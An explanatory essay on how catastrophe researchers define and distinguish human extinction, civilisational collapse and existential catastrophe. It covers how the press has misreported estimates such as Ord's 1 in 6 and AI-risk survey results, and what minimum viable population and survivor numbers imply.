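# Human extinction and civilisational collapse: how catastrophe researchers tell them apart

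## What do extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe mean?

Human extinction is the death of every human being, with no descendants. Civilisational collapse is the worldwide failure of government, industrial food, water, power, transport and communications, with some people surviving. The same disaster, such as a large nuclear war, might cause either one, and a collapse might lead to extinction later. The two outcomes are still very different, since a catastrophe could kill eight billion of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today and leave 300 million survivors.

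Researchers who study extinction and collapse come from philosophy, climate science, volcanology and several other disciplines. Many also use a third term, existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and only some collapses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, brought it to general readers in a 2020 book.

### Extinction and collapse

Extinction is easier to define than collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the strict biological definition, that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Their paper is about artificial intelligence, but the definition works for any cause. A catastrophe that killed billions would not meet it as long as anyone survived, even if only a few dozen people too old to have children. Such a group could not reproduce without help, but Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish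 this condition from extinction because concluding that one leads to the other requires further assumptions about biology, the remaining technology and how anyone uses it.

Collapse is a matter of degree, so a definition must specify what declines and how far. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes collapse as a decline in a society's capacity to provide essentials such as food, housing and security. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez gives a more exact test that can be applied to the whole world. She lists six critical systems: industrial agriculture, water transport and purification, power, transportation, telecommunications and effective governance. She counts a system as collapsed when it produces little or none of its usual output, and civilisation as collapsed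 when nearly all of these systems are down worldwide at the same time for more than six months.

By this test, an event would not count as collapse if one large region kept its farms, grid and government running. The Black Death would not have come close. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates that it killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, and perhaps one in ten people worldwide, and points out that civilisation did not collapse even in Europe.

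Rodriguez's test also does not specify a death toll. She doubts that a catastrophe that killed half of humanity but spared infrastructure and the climate would cause a collapse in her sense, since four billion survivors would probably keep the systems going somewhere. Most of the experts she spoke to agreed, but some others do not, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding after a disaster. The pessimists argue that modern supply systems are efficient in normal times but brittle under large shocks. They think losing 50% of the population or less could cause a collapse, though neither side has a precedent to cite.

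Other writers use "collapse" for something smaller. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines societal collapse as serious political fragmentation or state failure, together with a fairly rapid and lasting loss of capital and of the system's identity. One country could collapse in this sense while its neighbours continued to trade.

### Why extinction and unrecoverable collapse share a class

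Bostrom's best-known definition, from 2013, describes an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or threatens "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and an existential risk as the chance of such a catastrophe.

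Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, treats humanity's potential as the set of all the futures it could still bring about, some of them extraordinarily good. Extinction reduces the set to a single future, whatever happens on Earth without people. An unrecoverable collapse, after which survivors never regain a technological civilisation, reduces it to a handful of poor ones. Both count as existential catastrophes because humanity permanently loses nearly all of the good futures. Ord adds a third kind, an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form.

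By the same reasoning, a recoverable collapse is not an existential catastrophe. Suppose a war killed seven billion people and the survivors' descendants rebuilt over the next five hundred years. The war would be the worst event in human history, but the wide range of futures would be open again once they had rebuilt. The EA Forum's reference entry *Existential catastrophe* counts a collapse as existential only if it is both global and irreversible, and classes a global but reversible collapse as a global catastrophe.

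The class of existential catastrophes therefore rests on a judgement about value, which people can reject. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) counts an event as existential if it is about as bad as premature human extinction. She grants that this works only if premature extinction is enormously bad. Someone who thinks an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for particular people may see little loss in the absence of future generations, and some writers hold that other species would be better off without us. Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition "deeply ambiguous" because using it requires agreement on humanity's long-term values, and they do not think it a sound basis for scientific work. Their objection is strong where measurement is the aim, since a modeller can estimate deaths from failed harvests but hardly the share of humanity's potential lost with them.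 It has much less force against the word "extinction", which can be defined without a theory of value.

### Global catastrophic risk

Kemp and colleagues prefer thresholds based on deaths. They define global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing 25% of the world's population, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They use the term "global decimation risk" for a loss of 10%. They chose 10% because a loss of that size has a precedent and 25% because one that large does not, and they acknowledge that the figures are partly arbitrary. Ord mentions another definition, under which the death of 10% of humanity in a single disaster counts as a global catastrophe. Forecasters set their own cut-offs so that their questions have checkable answers.

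Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for a global catastrophe, or on how global catastrophic risk relates to existential risk. According to *The existential risk space of climate change*, existential risk can be either a subset of global catastrophic risk or a synonym for it. The subset reading is more useful here, since a global catastrophe may end in full recovery. It also fits *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, in which Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe a disaster as passing through stages. A catastrophe becomes global only if it spreads, and a global catastrophe ends in extinction only if it kills everyone or prevents a long-term recovery.

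### Three endpoints, and what a low probability means

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the worst outcomes into three endpoints. Human extinction has the biological meaning given above. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may live on, but humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilised future. In permanent human disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, though people might be numerous, healthy and well off. This differs a little from Ord's dystopia. A human dictatorship that could never fall would be a dystopia, but it might not count as disempowerment, because somebody would still control the direction of civilisation and Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how widely people must share influence for it to count as humanity's.

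The endpoints overlap. For example, extinction also ends civilisation. The events are therefore not independent, so Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying separate estimates of the chance of avoiding each endpoint to get the chance of avoiding all three.

They also warn against confusing the probability of an outcome with the outcome itself. A low chance of survival is not extinction, and neither a low chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a particular date makes a collapse irreversible. To show that a collapse is permanent, researchers have to explain why rebuilding would never be possible, which takes more evidence than showing that the damage was terrible.

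*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe less strictly than Bostrom does, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value here is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. It is unclear whether this meets Bostrom's definition. It seems wrong to deny that it is an existential catastrophe, since we would want to prevent it for the same reasons, but if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent.

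Greaves turns this into a formula. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α (E[V] − E[V | X])

Here V is the value of the future, E[V] is its expected value beforehand, and E[V | C] is its expected value given that C happens. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is "a large fraction", for which she thinks either 90% or 50% would be reasonable. (She goes on to prefer a refinement that counts only what C would cause, so that merely discovering an existing catastrophe does not count as a new one.)

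Suppose a collapse has a chance *r* of recovery, that recovery would restore everything of value, and that a permanent collapse would be no better than extinction. The expected loss is then a fraction 1 − *r* of what extinction would destroy, so the collapse counts as an existential catastrophe whenever *r* is below 1 − α. If α is 90%, any collapse with less than a 10% chance of recovery is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens. If α is 50%, the threshold rises to a 50% chance of recovery.

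Sienicki and Sienicki would say that the same event had not yet led to an endpoint. If the survivors rebuilt, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would describe two events, an existential catastrophe and then an "existential eucatastrophe". They take "eucatastrophe" from Tolkien, who used it for a sudden turn for the better.

The expected-value definition suits decisions made in advance, when nobody can know whether a collapse will be permanent. It is rather poorly suited to describing what a war or an eruption would do, because a reader may take "existential catastrophe" to mean that recovery is impossible when the writer means only that it is unlikely. Bostrom's definition uses the stricter sense, in which the loss has to be permanent, and Ord intends the same sense in his.

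### From shares of the dead to numbers of survivors

Catastrophes that kill close to 100% of people can leave very different numbers of survivors. The table applies the definitions to a world of 8.3 billion people.

| Share killed | Survivors | Human extinction? | Global catastrophe, by the 25% threshold of Kemp and colleagues? | Collapse, by the test of Rodriguez? | Existential catastrophe, in the strict sense? |
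|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million | No | Yes | Probably | Only if survivors never recover |
| 99% | 83 million | No | Yes | Almost certainly | Only if survivors never recover |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Only if survivors never recover |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | No | Yes | Yes | Only if survivors never recover or later die out |
| 100% | 0 | Yes | Yes | No survivors, so extinction instead | Yes |

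The collapse column needs some judgement because Rodriguez's test is about systems, so a death toll alone cannot settle it. With 830 million people left, roughly a tenth of today's population, some region might keep its power and water on, but 830,000 people, about the population of one large city, could not run industrial agriculture or telecommunications at anything near today's scale. The global catastrophe column assumes severe disruption of food and other critical systems, which Kemp and colleagues require in addition to the deaths.

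The difference between a probability and an outcome matters most in the row with 8,300 survivors. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, so a world with 8,300 people left would be in extreme danger but not extinct. She puts the minimum viable population, the smallest group likely to persist over many generations given inbreeding and bad luck, at between 100 and 1,000 people, provided that the sexes are reasonably balanced. A smaller group would not necessarily die out. Rodriguez gives the example of the Ashkenazi Jews, some 10 million people today, who descend from a population of about 350 that lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly.

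### What the definitions leave vague

Definitions of collapse differ on how long it must last. Rodriguez sets a minimum of six months and no maximum, so her definition covers both a world that restores its power and government in the eighth month and one whose people farm by hand for a thousand years. Sienicki and Sienicki require a "large and persistent decline" but propose no number, and they note that societies might stay reduced for centuries while recovery remained possible. Anyone applying their definition would have to choose which functions matter, measure the loss and decide what counts as restoring them.

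That last decision is awkward. In their view, recovery requires only enough capacity for a viable civilised future, not a return to today's institutions or technologies. Their definition leaves unclear whether a world that never advanced beyond sailing ships and printing presses would count as recovered.

The definitions also differ on whether successors to humanity count as survival. Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction in terms of *Homo sapiens*, and classify it as existential because they assume nobody else would carry on humanity's prospects. Cotton-Barratt and Ord refer to the end of "our descendants". Greaves argues that replacing *Homo sapiens* with a different species, or even with artificial beings, need not be a catastrophe if the newcomers are as intelligent and sentient as we are. Similarly, a passage from Ord's book, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just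 about humanity?*, shows that his focus on humanity does not exclude the value of successors. In the interview he speaks of "humanity or our rightful heirs", which includes descendants who have evolved, and digital beings that fulfil our potential. It excludes an unrelated intelligent species that evolved on Earth after we were gone, though Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" would strictly include that too.

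These disagreements matter for changes that take many thousands of years and for technologies that might create new kinds of beings, but not for a nuclear winter or a volcanic eruption. Most of the deaths in those disasters would occur within a few years, far too fast for a successor species to evolve.

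## Why are extinction and collapse so often confused?

Extinction and collapse are easy to define separately, but many common phrases fit both. According to the EA Forum entry on existential catastrophe, people who speak loosely of "the end of the world" generally mean some form of civilisational collapse, though the literal meaning is that nobody survives. "Wipe out humanity" is also ambiguous because it can mean killing everyone or nearly everyone. Even careful writers use ambiguous phrases. Ord defines his terms strictly in print, but in an interview for Oxford Alumni's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* he puts "the chance we don't get through the next hundred years" at about 1 in 6, and adds that there is an appreciable chance "that this is the end". A reader who had not seen his definition would probably think he meant extinction.

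A poll from May 2023 shows how a vague phrase can be reported as different kinds of catastrophe. Ipsos surveyed 4,415 Americans about AI for the news agency Reuters. According to Ipsos's summary, quoted in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated 2024) by the research group AI Impacts, 61% believed the uncontrollable effects of AI could be so harmful as to "risk humankind's future". Reuters kept close to that wording in its headline, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), but the article said they believed AI "could threaten civilization". Business Insider reported that they believed AI poses "an existential threat to humanity". Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, cited the figure as a sign of public support in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The poll's wording doesn't show whether the 61% had extinction,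 collapse or a permanently worse society in mind.

### Umbrella terms

Umbrella terms cause more confusion when they are attached to a number. Ord's 1 in 6 is his estimate for existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, not for extinction alone. The headline of the data scientist Steven Stern's *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* (2023) applies the figure to extinction, though the opening lines describe it correctly. getAbstract, a book-summary service, reports it as the chance "that civilization collapses". Scholars also make the mistake. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) tabulates Ord's figures for separate hazards, such as 1 in 30 for an engineered pandemic and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, as the chances of each "actually causing human extinction". AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) was more accurate, keeping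 "existential catastrophe" in the headline and explaining Ord's figure for natural risks as the chance of extinction or "irrevocable civilization collapse".

Ord's 1 in 6 is his estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so misreading the figure as the probability of extinction can only overstate his estimate of that risk. Misreading it as the probability of collapse could err in either direction. Ord leaves out collapses from which people recover, so the chance of a collapse could be higher than 1 in 6, but he includes extinctions and dystopias that might involve no collapse, so it could also be lower.

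The term "p(doom)", slang among AI researchers for the probability of a disastrous outcome from AI, is also used inconsistently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces it as the risk of human extinction, but defines it in a footnote as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a campaign page by If Anyone Builds It, uses it for extinction "or similarly disastrous outcomes". Anyone comparing two researchers' figures needs to know which meaning each intended.

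Global catastrophe, the broadest of the umbrella terms, led to a public correction in 2016, as Sandman (2016) describes in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*. A research group called the Global Priorities Project published a report on events that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. The group took a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction from a review of climate economics for the British government, and noted in a large pull-quote that, if this figure was right, human extinction was over five times likelier than a car crash to be what killed a typical person. The Atlantic ran the comparison under the headline "Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely". Other outlets followed, with articles including *Death by Human Extinction Far More Likely Than by Car Crash* (Harthorne, 2016) and *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (Geier, 2016).

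The Stern Review had assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction, rather than estimating it, in order to discuss how much weight to give future generations. After a critic pointed this out on Tumblr, the Global Priorities Project published an erratum and The Atlantic amended its article. Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, adds that a figure for extinction would if anything be too low for events that kill a tenth of humanity, since an event that kills everyone also kills a tenth. That is true, but the headlines were still wrong to use "extinction" for disasters that most people would survive.

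Vice also used the figure of 0.1% a year, which compounds to a 9.5% chance of extinction over a century. Vice called this low beside two other estimates, a 19% chance of extinction this century from a 2008 expert survey and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50:50 odds. But Rees was estimating whether civilisation would get through the century, and someone could accept his odds and still think extinction very unlikely.

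### A survey question with two outcomes in it

Survey designers sometimes deliberately combine extinction with other outcomes. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. Some saw a question about how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Others saw either a version that specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause or one that set a limit of 100 years. All respondents also answered a question about how good or bad advanced AI would be in the long run, in which the worst category was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

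The median answer was 5% on every version of the question except the one about control, where it was 10%. Depending on the wording, the share who put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more ranged from 37.8%, on the broader question, to 51.4%.

None of the versions is about extinction alone. A respondent who answered 10% might have put nine points on disempowerment and one on extinction, or the reverse. Grace and colleagues note that answers to the broader question were close to answers to the other three, and suggest that most of its "extremely bad" answers refer to extinction or permanent disempowerment rather than something milder. This is reasonable, but it does not separate extinction from disempowerment. The survey does not measure collapse either, since people could lose control of the future while the power stations kept running. Even so, the paper presents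 these results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?"

The results also show that small changes in wording affected the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so the version about control should have drawn an equal or lower estimate. It drew a higher one, with a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

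In the press the second half of the question tended to disappear. The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* restored "other extremely bad outcomes" only in the text. Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* became "an extinction-level event" lower down. The survey team chose its words more carefully in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which gives the median as a 5% chance of "something like human extinction". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, reuses the question with small changes and calls its subject existential risk. That label covers both outcomes in the question. (The audience's median answer fell between 40% and 60%, which probably reflects who chose to attend.)

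### Hazards on one list

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should rank as a worldwide priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

The statement links only AI to extinction. It gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples of "societal-scale risks", a much wider class, and the signatories made no claim about how likely any of the three was or whether a nuclear war could kill everyone. One signatory, the climate scientist Alan Robock, has spent years modelling nuclear winter and thinks it unlikely to cause human extinction. But because "extinction" comes before all three hazards, a hurried reader may well apply the word to all of them.

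The Center's press release encouraged a different misreading. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* made a similar change. The original wording, "alongside", placed the hazards on the same list of priorities, whereas "on par" compares their size. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack revives the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race, and that the slow, uncertain cascades of a nuclear winter are a better comparison.

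### From "most people" to "everyone"

A writer can also begin with a prediction about most people and end with one about the whole species. Steven Starr, a senior scientist at the campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility, does this in *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, published by the Federation of American Scientists. He predicts that smoke from a large nuclear war would end growing seasons for perhaps a decade, and that "most humans and large animals" would starve. He then asks whether "the few remaining survivors" could live in a radioactive, toxic environment. He calls it "debatable" whether nuclear winter could cause extinction, and sees no need for "an unwinnable academic debate as to whether any humans will survive". Two paragraphs later, he calls nuclear arsenals "a self-destruct mechanism for the human race".

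Starr's evidence about harvests helps estimate how many people would starve, but it doesn't directly address whether the last few million would. If "most" of today's population died, four billion people could be left or only a few thousand, and the case for extinction depends on which. Starr sets aside the debate over extinction, although his title suggests he will address it.

The same organisation published a more careful treatment, Baum's *The Risk of Nuclear Winter* (2015), which distinguishes between billions of deaths from famine, permanent harm to civilisation, and extinction. Baum thinks extinction is too uncertain to dismiss, but his argument does not depend on it, because small groups of survivors might never rebuild.

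Writers may confuse extinction with collapse partly because of where they live. *Critique of nuclear extinction* (Martin, 1982) suggests that white westerners tend to equate the destruction of their own societies with the destruction of humanity, and to assume that everyone else depends on them to survive. Martin, a physicist active in the peace movement, expected a major nuclear war to kill 400 to 450 million people directly, mostly in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union, with famine and epidemics perhaps adding several hundred million. These totals are badly out of date, as he wrote before the main climate modelling of nuclear winter. Baum cites an estimate that a war with only 100 weapons would put two billion people at risk of starvation. Martin's point about perspective does not depend on his totals, though a nuclear winter would spread the deaths far beyond the countries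 at war.

In 2018 climate writers argued publicly about whether climate change would lead to extinction or collapse. The Guardian had interviewed the social scientist Mayer Hillman, who thought humanity was probably doomed, and many readers objected to what they saw as defeatism. *Extinction vs. Collapse* (Resilience, 2018), by Samuel Miller McDonald, describes two camps on Twitter. One was mostly convinced that extinction was coming, while the other thought collapse was possible but extinction from climate change was highly unlikely and would certainly not happen in their lifetimes.

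McDonald tries to judge between extinction and collapse, and lists a lot of evidence, including melting ice, collapsing insect populations, record fossil fuel emissions and governments that will not act. Nearly all of it concerns the strain on societies and ecosystems. He says little about whether small groups could survive somewhere, and finds reasons on both sides. He concludes that nobody can know how likely extinction is, and wonders whether the difference matters.

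He first compares extinction with a world in which "all but a thousand of us" die, and in the next sentence with the deaths of "a few billion or 5 billion people" out of seven billion. A thousand survivors would be close to extinction, by Rodriguez's estimates, while 5 billion deaths would leave two billion people, about as many as were alive in the 1920s. McDonald asks whether the deaths of billions and the deaths of everyone might be morally equivalent. That is a fair question about values, but answering it cannot settle the factual dispute between the two camps.

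### Who gains from the stronger word

Campaigners have a reason to say "extinction" if they can. The best-known example is Jonathan Schell's 1982 book on nuclear war, *The Fate of the Earth*. According to *The fate of extinction arguments* (Martin, 1983), Schell held that extinction was immeasurably more significant than even the largest massacre short of it. On that view, even a modest chance of extinction outweighs a near-certainty of billions of deaths, so a campaigner who stops saying "extinction" gives up most of the argument.

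In *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"*, the Australian climate scientist Barrie Pittock (1984) openly made the political case for raising the possibility of extinction. He argued that this possibility "makes a qualitative difference to how we view nuclear weapons", because it leaves deterrence as their only possible justification and also makes the risks of deterrence unacceptable. In his experience, people already felt helpless and would act only if they felt personally threatened but had some hope. He also defended Schell, who had said explicitly that extinction was not certain. An advocate can therefore warn of extinction without misstating the evidence, as long as they say that it is uncertain.

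Martin argued that people who believed nuclear war would cause extinction based this first on fallout, then on damage to the ozone layer, and then on nuclear winter, keeping the belief each time the science behind the last version weakened. Pittock thought Martin was biased towards dismissing the possibility, and disputed his reading of both the ozone research and the climate research. Martin thought campaigners' exaggeration was usually sincere, with motives they might not notice in themselves. Those whose warnings are ignored may make them more extreme, and those who have given years to one cause may need it to be the most important one. He also thought that belief in extinction suits people who do nothing, since there is no point in trying if everyone is going to die.

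It is unclear whether the stronger word, "extinction", works. Sandman argues that too much fear pushes people into denial, and that they ignore dangers they feel unable to affect. Martin cites experiments, on smoking for example, in which strong accounts of danger changed behaviour less than milder ones. But these experiments are weak evidence about whether "extinction" persuades voters more than "collapse", because smokers can act on a warning by quitting, while no individual can prevent nuclear war. Writers face a similar choice with numbers. Stern suspects that the 1 in 6 estimate caught on partly because 1 in 100 is easy to ignore and 1 in 3 sounds hysterical.

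Sceptics also benefit from the confusion, because extinction is the hardest claim to prove and so the easiest to attack. A reader who sees it refuted may conclude that the danger was imaginary. Sagan (1983), the astronomer who did most to publicise nuclear winter, complained that some policymakers dismissed talk of extinction as alarmist and thought it unwise to frighten the public when, in their view, the country needed its weapons. *Irresponsible Warnings*, a review of Schell's book in the libertarian magazine Reason, treats his philosophy and his call for abolition as resting on the claim that the species is in mortal danger. If so, refuting that claim would defeat both. Yet the prospect of a war that killed a billion people without causing extinction would still be a strong reason to get rid of the weapons. Similarly, Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* says a little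 maths shows that extinction "wouldn't be that easy". That may be right, but it leaves open whether AI could kill billions.

These examples show that the opportunity exists, but not that sceptics take it deliberately. Martin did not take it, because in the same article where he rejected the claim that nuclear war would cause human extinction, he insisted that consequences "well short of extinction" would justify the greatest efforts against nuclear war.

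### Does the public confuse them too?

There is little good evidence on why people confuse extinction with collapse. Polls on AI come closest, but some pollsters mix the two outcomes themselves. In a March 2023 survey by the firm Public First, listed by AI Impacts, the median respondent put the risk of AI driving humanity extinct within a hundred years at 1%. Among those who chose less than 1%, the most common reason, picked by 53%, was about civilisation rather than extinction: "human civilization is more likely to be destroyed by other factors".

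The same firm found that 28% of respondents saw a real risk of AI leading to a breakdown of civilisation. That share can't be compared with a median probability, so it doesn't show that people find collapse more plausible than extinction. Three months later another group, Rethink Priorities, got a median of 15% for extinction from AI by 2100. The fifteenfold gap between the two polls' median estimates suggests that much of the difference came from the format of the questions. A better test would be to ask the same people, in the same format, how likely it is that a disaster kills everyone and how likely it is that one destroys civilisation but leaves survivors.

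The evidence on the press is firmer. Coverage of Ord's figure, the AI survey and the 2016 report shows that established outlets have reported one outcome as the other. But these are only a few mistaken headlines, and measuring how often such mistakes happen would require counting them across a representative sample of stories.

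## What would it take to kill everyone rather than nearly everyone?

A catastrophe that killed 99% of the world's population would leave about 83 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany. For humanity to go extinct, something must also kill these survivors or stop them raising enough children, and whatever caused the first deaths may be unable to do that. In 80,000 Hours' *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence*, Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a disease that kills 10% of those it infects. Even if everyone caught it, it could not kill more than 10% of the population.

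Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a process that could devastate institutions worldwide would need an additional mechanism to eliminate the survivors. Extinction could also happen without a prior collapse. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, a podcast interview by Wiblin and Harris (2021), Rodriguez agrees that an asteroid even bigger than the one that killed the dinosaurs might have much the same effect everywhere and kill everyone. Most of the disagreement is about disasters that would leave some people alive, which are harder to judge.

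### Why the last survivors are the hardest to kill

The people who survive a disaster tend to be those who lived furthest from the damage, had food in store, or depended least on the systems that failed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that people live all over the planet, and that some go months without outside contact or keep several years' worth of food.

Disasters affect some places much more than others. A nuclear winter, for example, would cool the northern continents far more than New Zealand. In an interview, Rodriguez says she thinks 80,000 survivors would be more like groups of 5,000 in many places, with different weather, food and neighbours. She says it is easy to picture them instead as a small city, which a single flood or epidemic might destroy.

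Survivors could also live on leftover food, fuel, medicine and tools while they learned to farm or fish. Rodriguez calls this time the "grace period", a term she borrows from Lewis Dartnell. It would be longer if there were fewer survivors. She estimates that the supplies would support billions of people for several months to a year, and 800 million people for somewhere between a year and a decade or more. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years, though much of the food would spoil long before then.

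These figures are rough. In the interview she says that if four billion survivors shared the world's grain equally, it would last a week or two, far less time than she estimates in her study. One reader of the study calculated that stocks just before the northern harvest would last about three months, half as long as stocks at the end of the year. For the two more severe cases, she assumes that the disaster destroys 55% of supplies, because about 55% of people live in countries that have nuclear weapons or belong to a nuclear alliance.

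Many people already know how to feed themselves without industry. Rodriguez estimates that there are one to two billion subsistence farmers, and that after a disaster that killed half of humanity, at least 10% of the surviving farmers, or more than 50 million people, would still have the land and tools they need. Carl Shulman, who researches catastrophic risks, replied that 10% looked like an extreme lower bound. Rodriguez also counts the 3.7 million Americans who call themselves "preppers". Most only store tins, but if 1% could live off the land, that would be 37,000 people.

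### How few people could repopulate the world?

Any estimate of a species' minimum viable population depends on how likely the population must be to persist, and for how long. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* uses a 99% chance of persisting for 100 years, and also requires the population to keep more than 90% of its genetic diversity.

Estimates of the minimum viable population for humans vary widely. Rodriguez's range of 100 to 1,000 is mainly about genetic diversity, and one reader objected that the term normally also covers natural disasters and other bad luck. Another reader traced her range to a paper by the economist Robin Hanson and the work it cites. That reader thought the real minimum was probably lower, because badly inbred people could still have children and natural selection would slowly remove the harmful genes.

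Several other estimates come from people planning voyages to the stars lasting generations. *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (2018) found by simulation that 98 people would be enough, compared with earlier estimates of 150 to 180 and of 14,000 to 44,000. The lowest figure depends on a mating scheme designed to avoid inbreeding, which the survivors of a war could hardly follow. The highest comes from a calculation meant to preserve the most genetic diversity. *World ships* (2020) accepts that a few hundred people could be enough with careful mating, but calls such numbers precarious for the first few generations. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) concludes from these disagreements that "no universal founding number follows".

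*Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) cites about 5,000 as the median minimum viable population across surveys of many species in the wild, so it is not an estimate for humans specifically. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a forecasting tournament on existential risk counted any event that reduced humanity to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. The tournament's forecasts of "extinction" therefore include outcomes in which thousands of people are still alive.

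The genetic part of the problem builds up gradually. In the standard model, the inbreeding coefficient F (the chance that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor) after *t* generations is

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ

Nₑ is the effective population size, which is usually smaller than the headcount because some people have no children and others have many. With an effective size of 400, the inbreeding coefficient F reaches 4.88% after 40 generations, or about a thousand years. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* also estimates how strongly inbreeding reduces survival, and its range implies a fall in survival of 7% to 11%. With an effective size of 50, F would reach 33% and survival would fall by about 39% to 56%. The population would still grow if parents who would otherwise raise six children to adulthood raised about three, but parents who would otherwise raise three would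 not replace themselves.

Falling below the threshold therefore raises the risk of extinction without making it certain, as the small founding population of Ashkenazi Jews shows. In the interview, Rodriguez mentions tigers that recovered from about forty animals, although with a lot of human help. She thinks even 300 people worldwide might be enough if they could find one another within a few generations. Conservation biologists would be more cautious. An old rule of thumb sets the minimum effective population size at 50 to limit inbreeding in the short term and 500 to preserve the ability to adapt. Frankham (2014), in *50/500 or 100/1000 debate is not about the time frame*, defends doubling both numbers and reports that including inbreeding in models of threatened species shortened their median time to extinction by 30% to 40%.

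Small populations can also die out by chance, and a recent study suggests this risk is greater for survivors than it would be if their births and deaths were independent. With independent births and deaths, bad luck would average out as a group grew, and the volatility of its growth rate would fall with the square root of its size. Hamilton and Walker (2025), in *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse*, tested this against census records of 228 indigenous populations in Brazil and found that volatility fell only with the fourth root of size. People who share food, land and infections tend to do well or badly together, so a community of 400 fluctuated as if it had only about 20 independent members. Hamilton and Walker infer that a population that would need 100 people to persist if their fates were independent may need 10,000.

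The figure of 10,000 is an extrapolation from the scaling law, not an observed threshold. The median census count in the data was 414 people, and the populations grew by an average of about 3% a year, which means many groups far smaller than 10,000 were doing well. But the records may miss groups that died out before anyone counted them. Epidemics after contact with outsiders also hit many Amazonian groups, which probably made their numbers swing more than an isolated group's would.

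### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez's 2020 study is the most detailed attempt to work out whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She leaves out later disasters and centuries of stagnation. She counts a fall below the minimum viable population as extinction, so she regards her estimates as upper bounds.

In her first case, something like a pandemic kills 50% of people but leaves infrastructure and the climate intact. She calls extinction "exceedingly unlikely" even if civilisation collapsed. In that event, she expects violent competition for supplies to reduce the four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. After that, up to 10 million people could live as hunter-gatherers, or hundreds of millions as skilled subsistence farmers.

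Shulman strongly disagreed that the second wave of deaths would be so large. With half as many people to feed, the survivors would have twice the stored food per person, and could farm the best half of the land and run the best half of the power plants. The Black Death did not reduce food production per survivor. Another reader expected industrial civilisation to fail because fear of infection would keep essential workers at home. If cooperation also broke down beyond groups of about 100, they thought, people would probably have to live by hunting and gathering, perhaps after desperate survivors had wiped out many edible plants and animals. If there were far more people than the land could feed and they shared the food fairly equally, everyone would starve. This would cause extinction only if it happened in every region.

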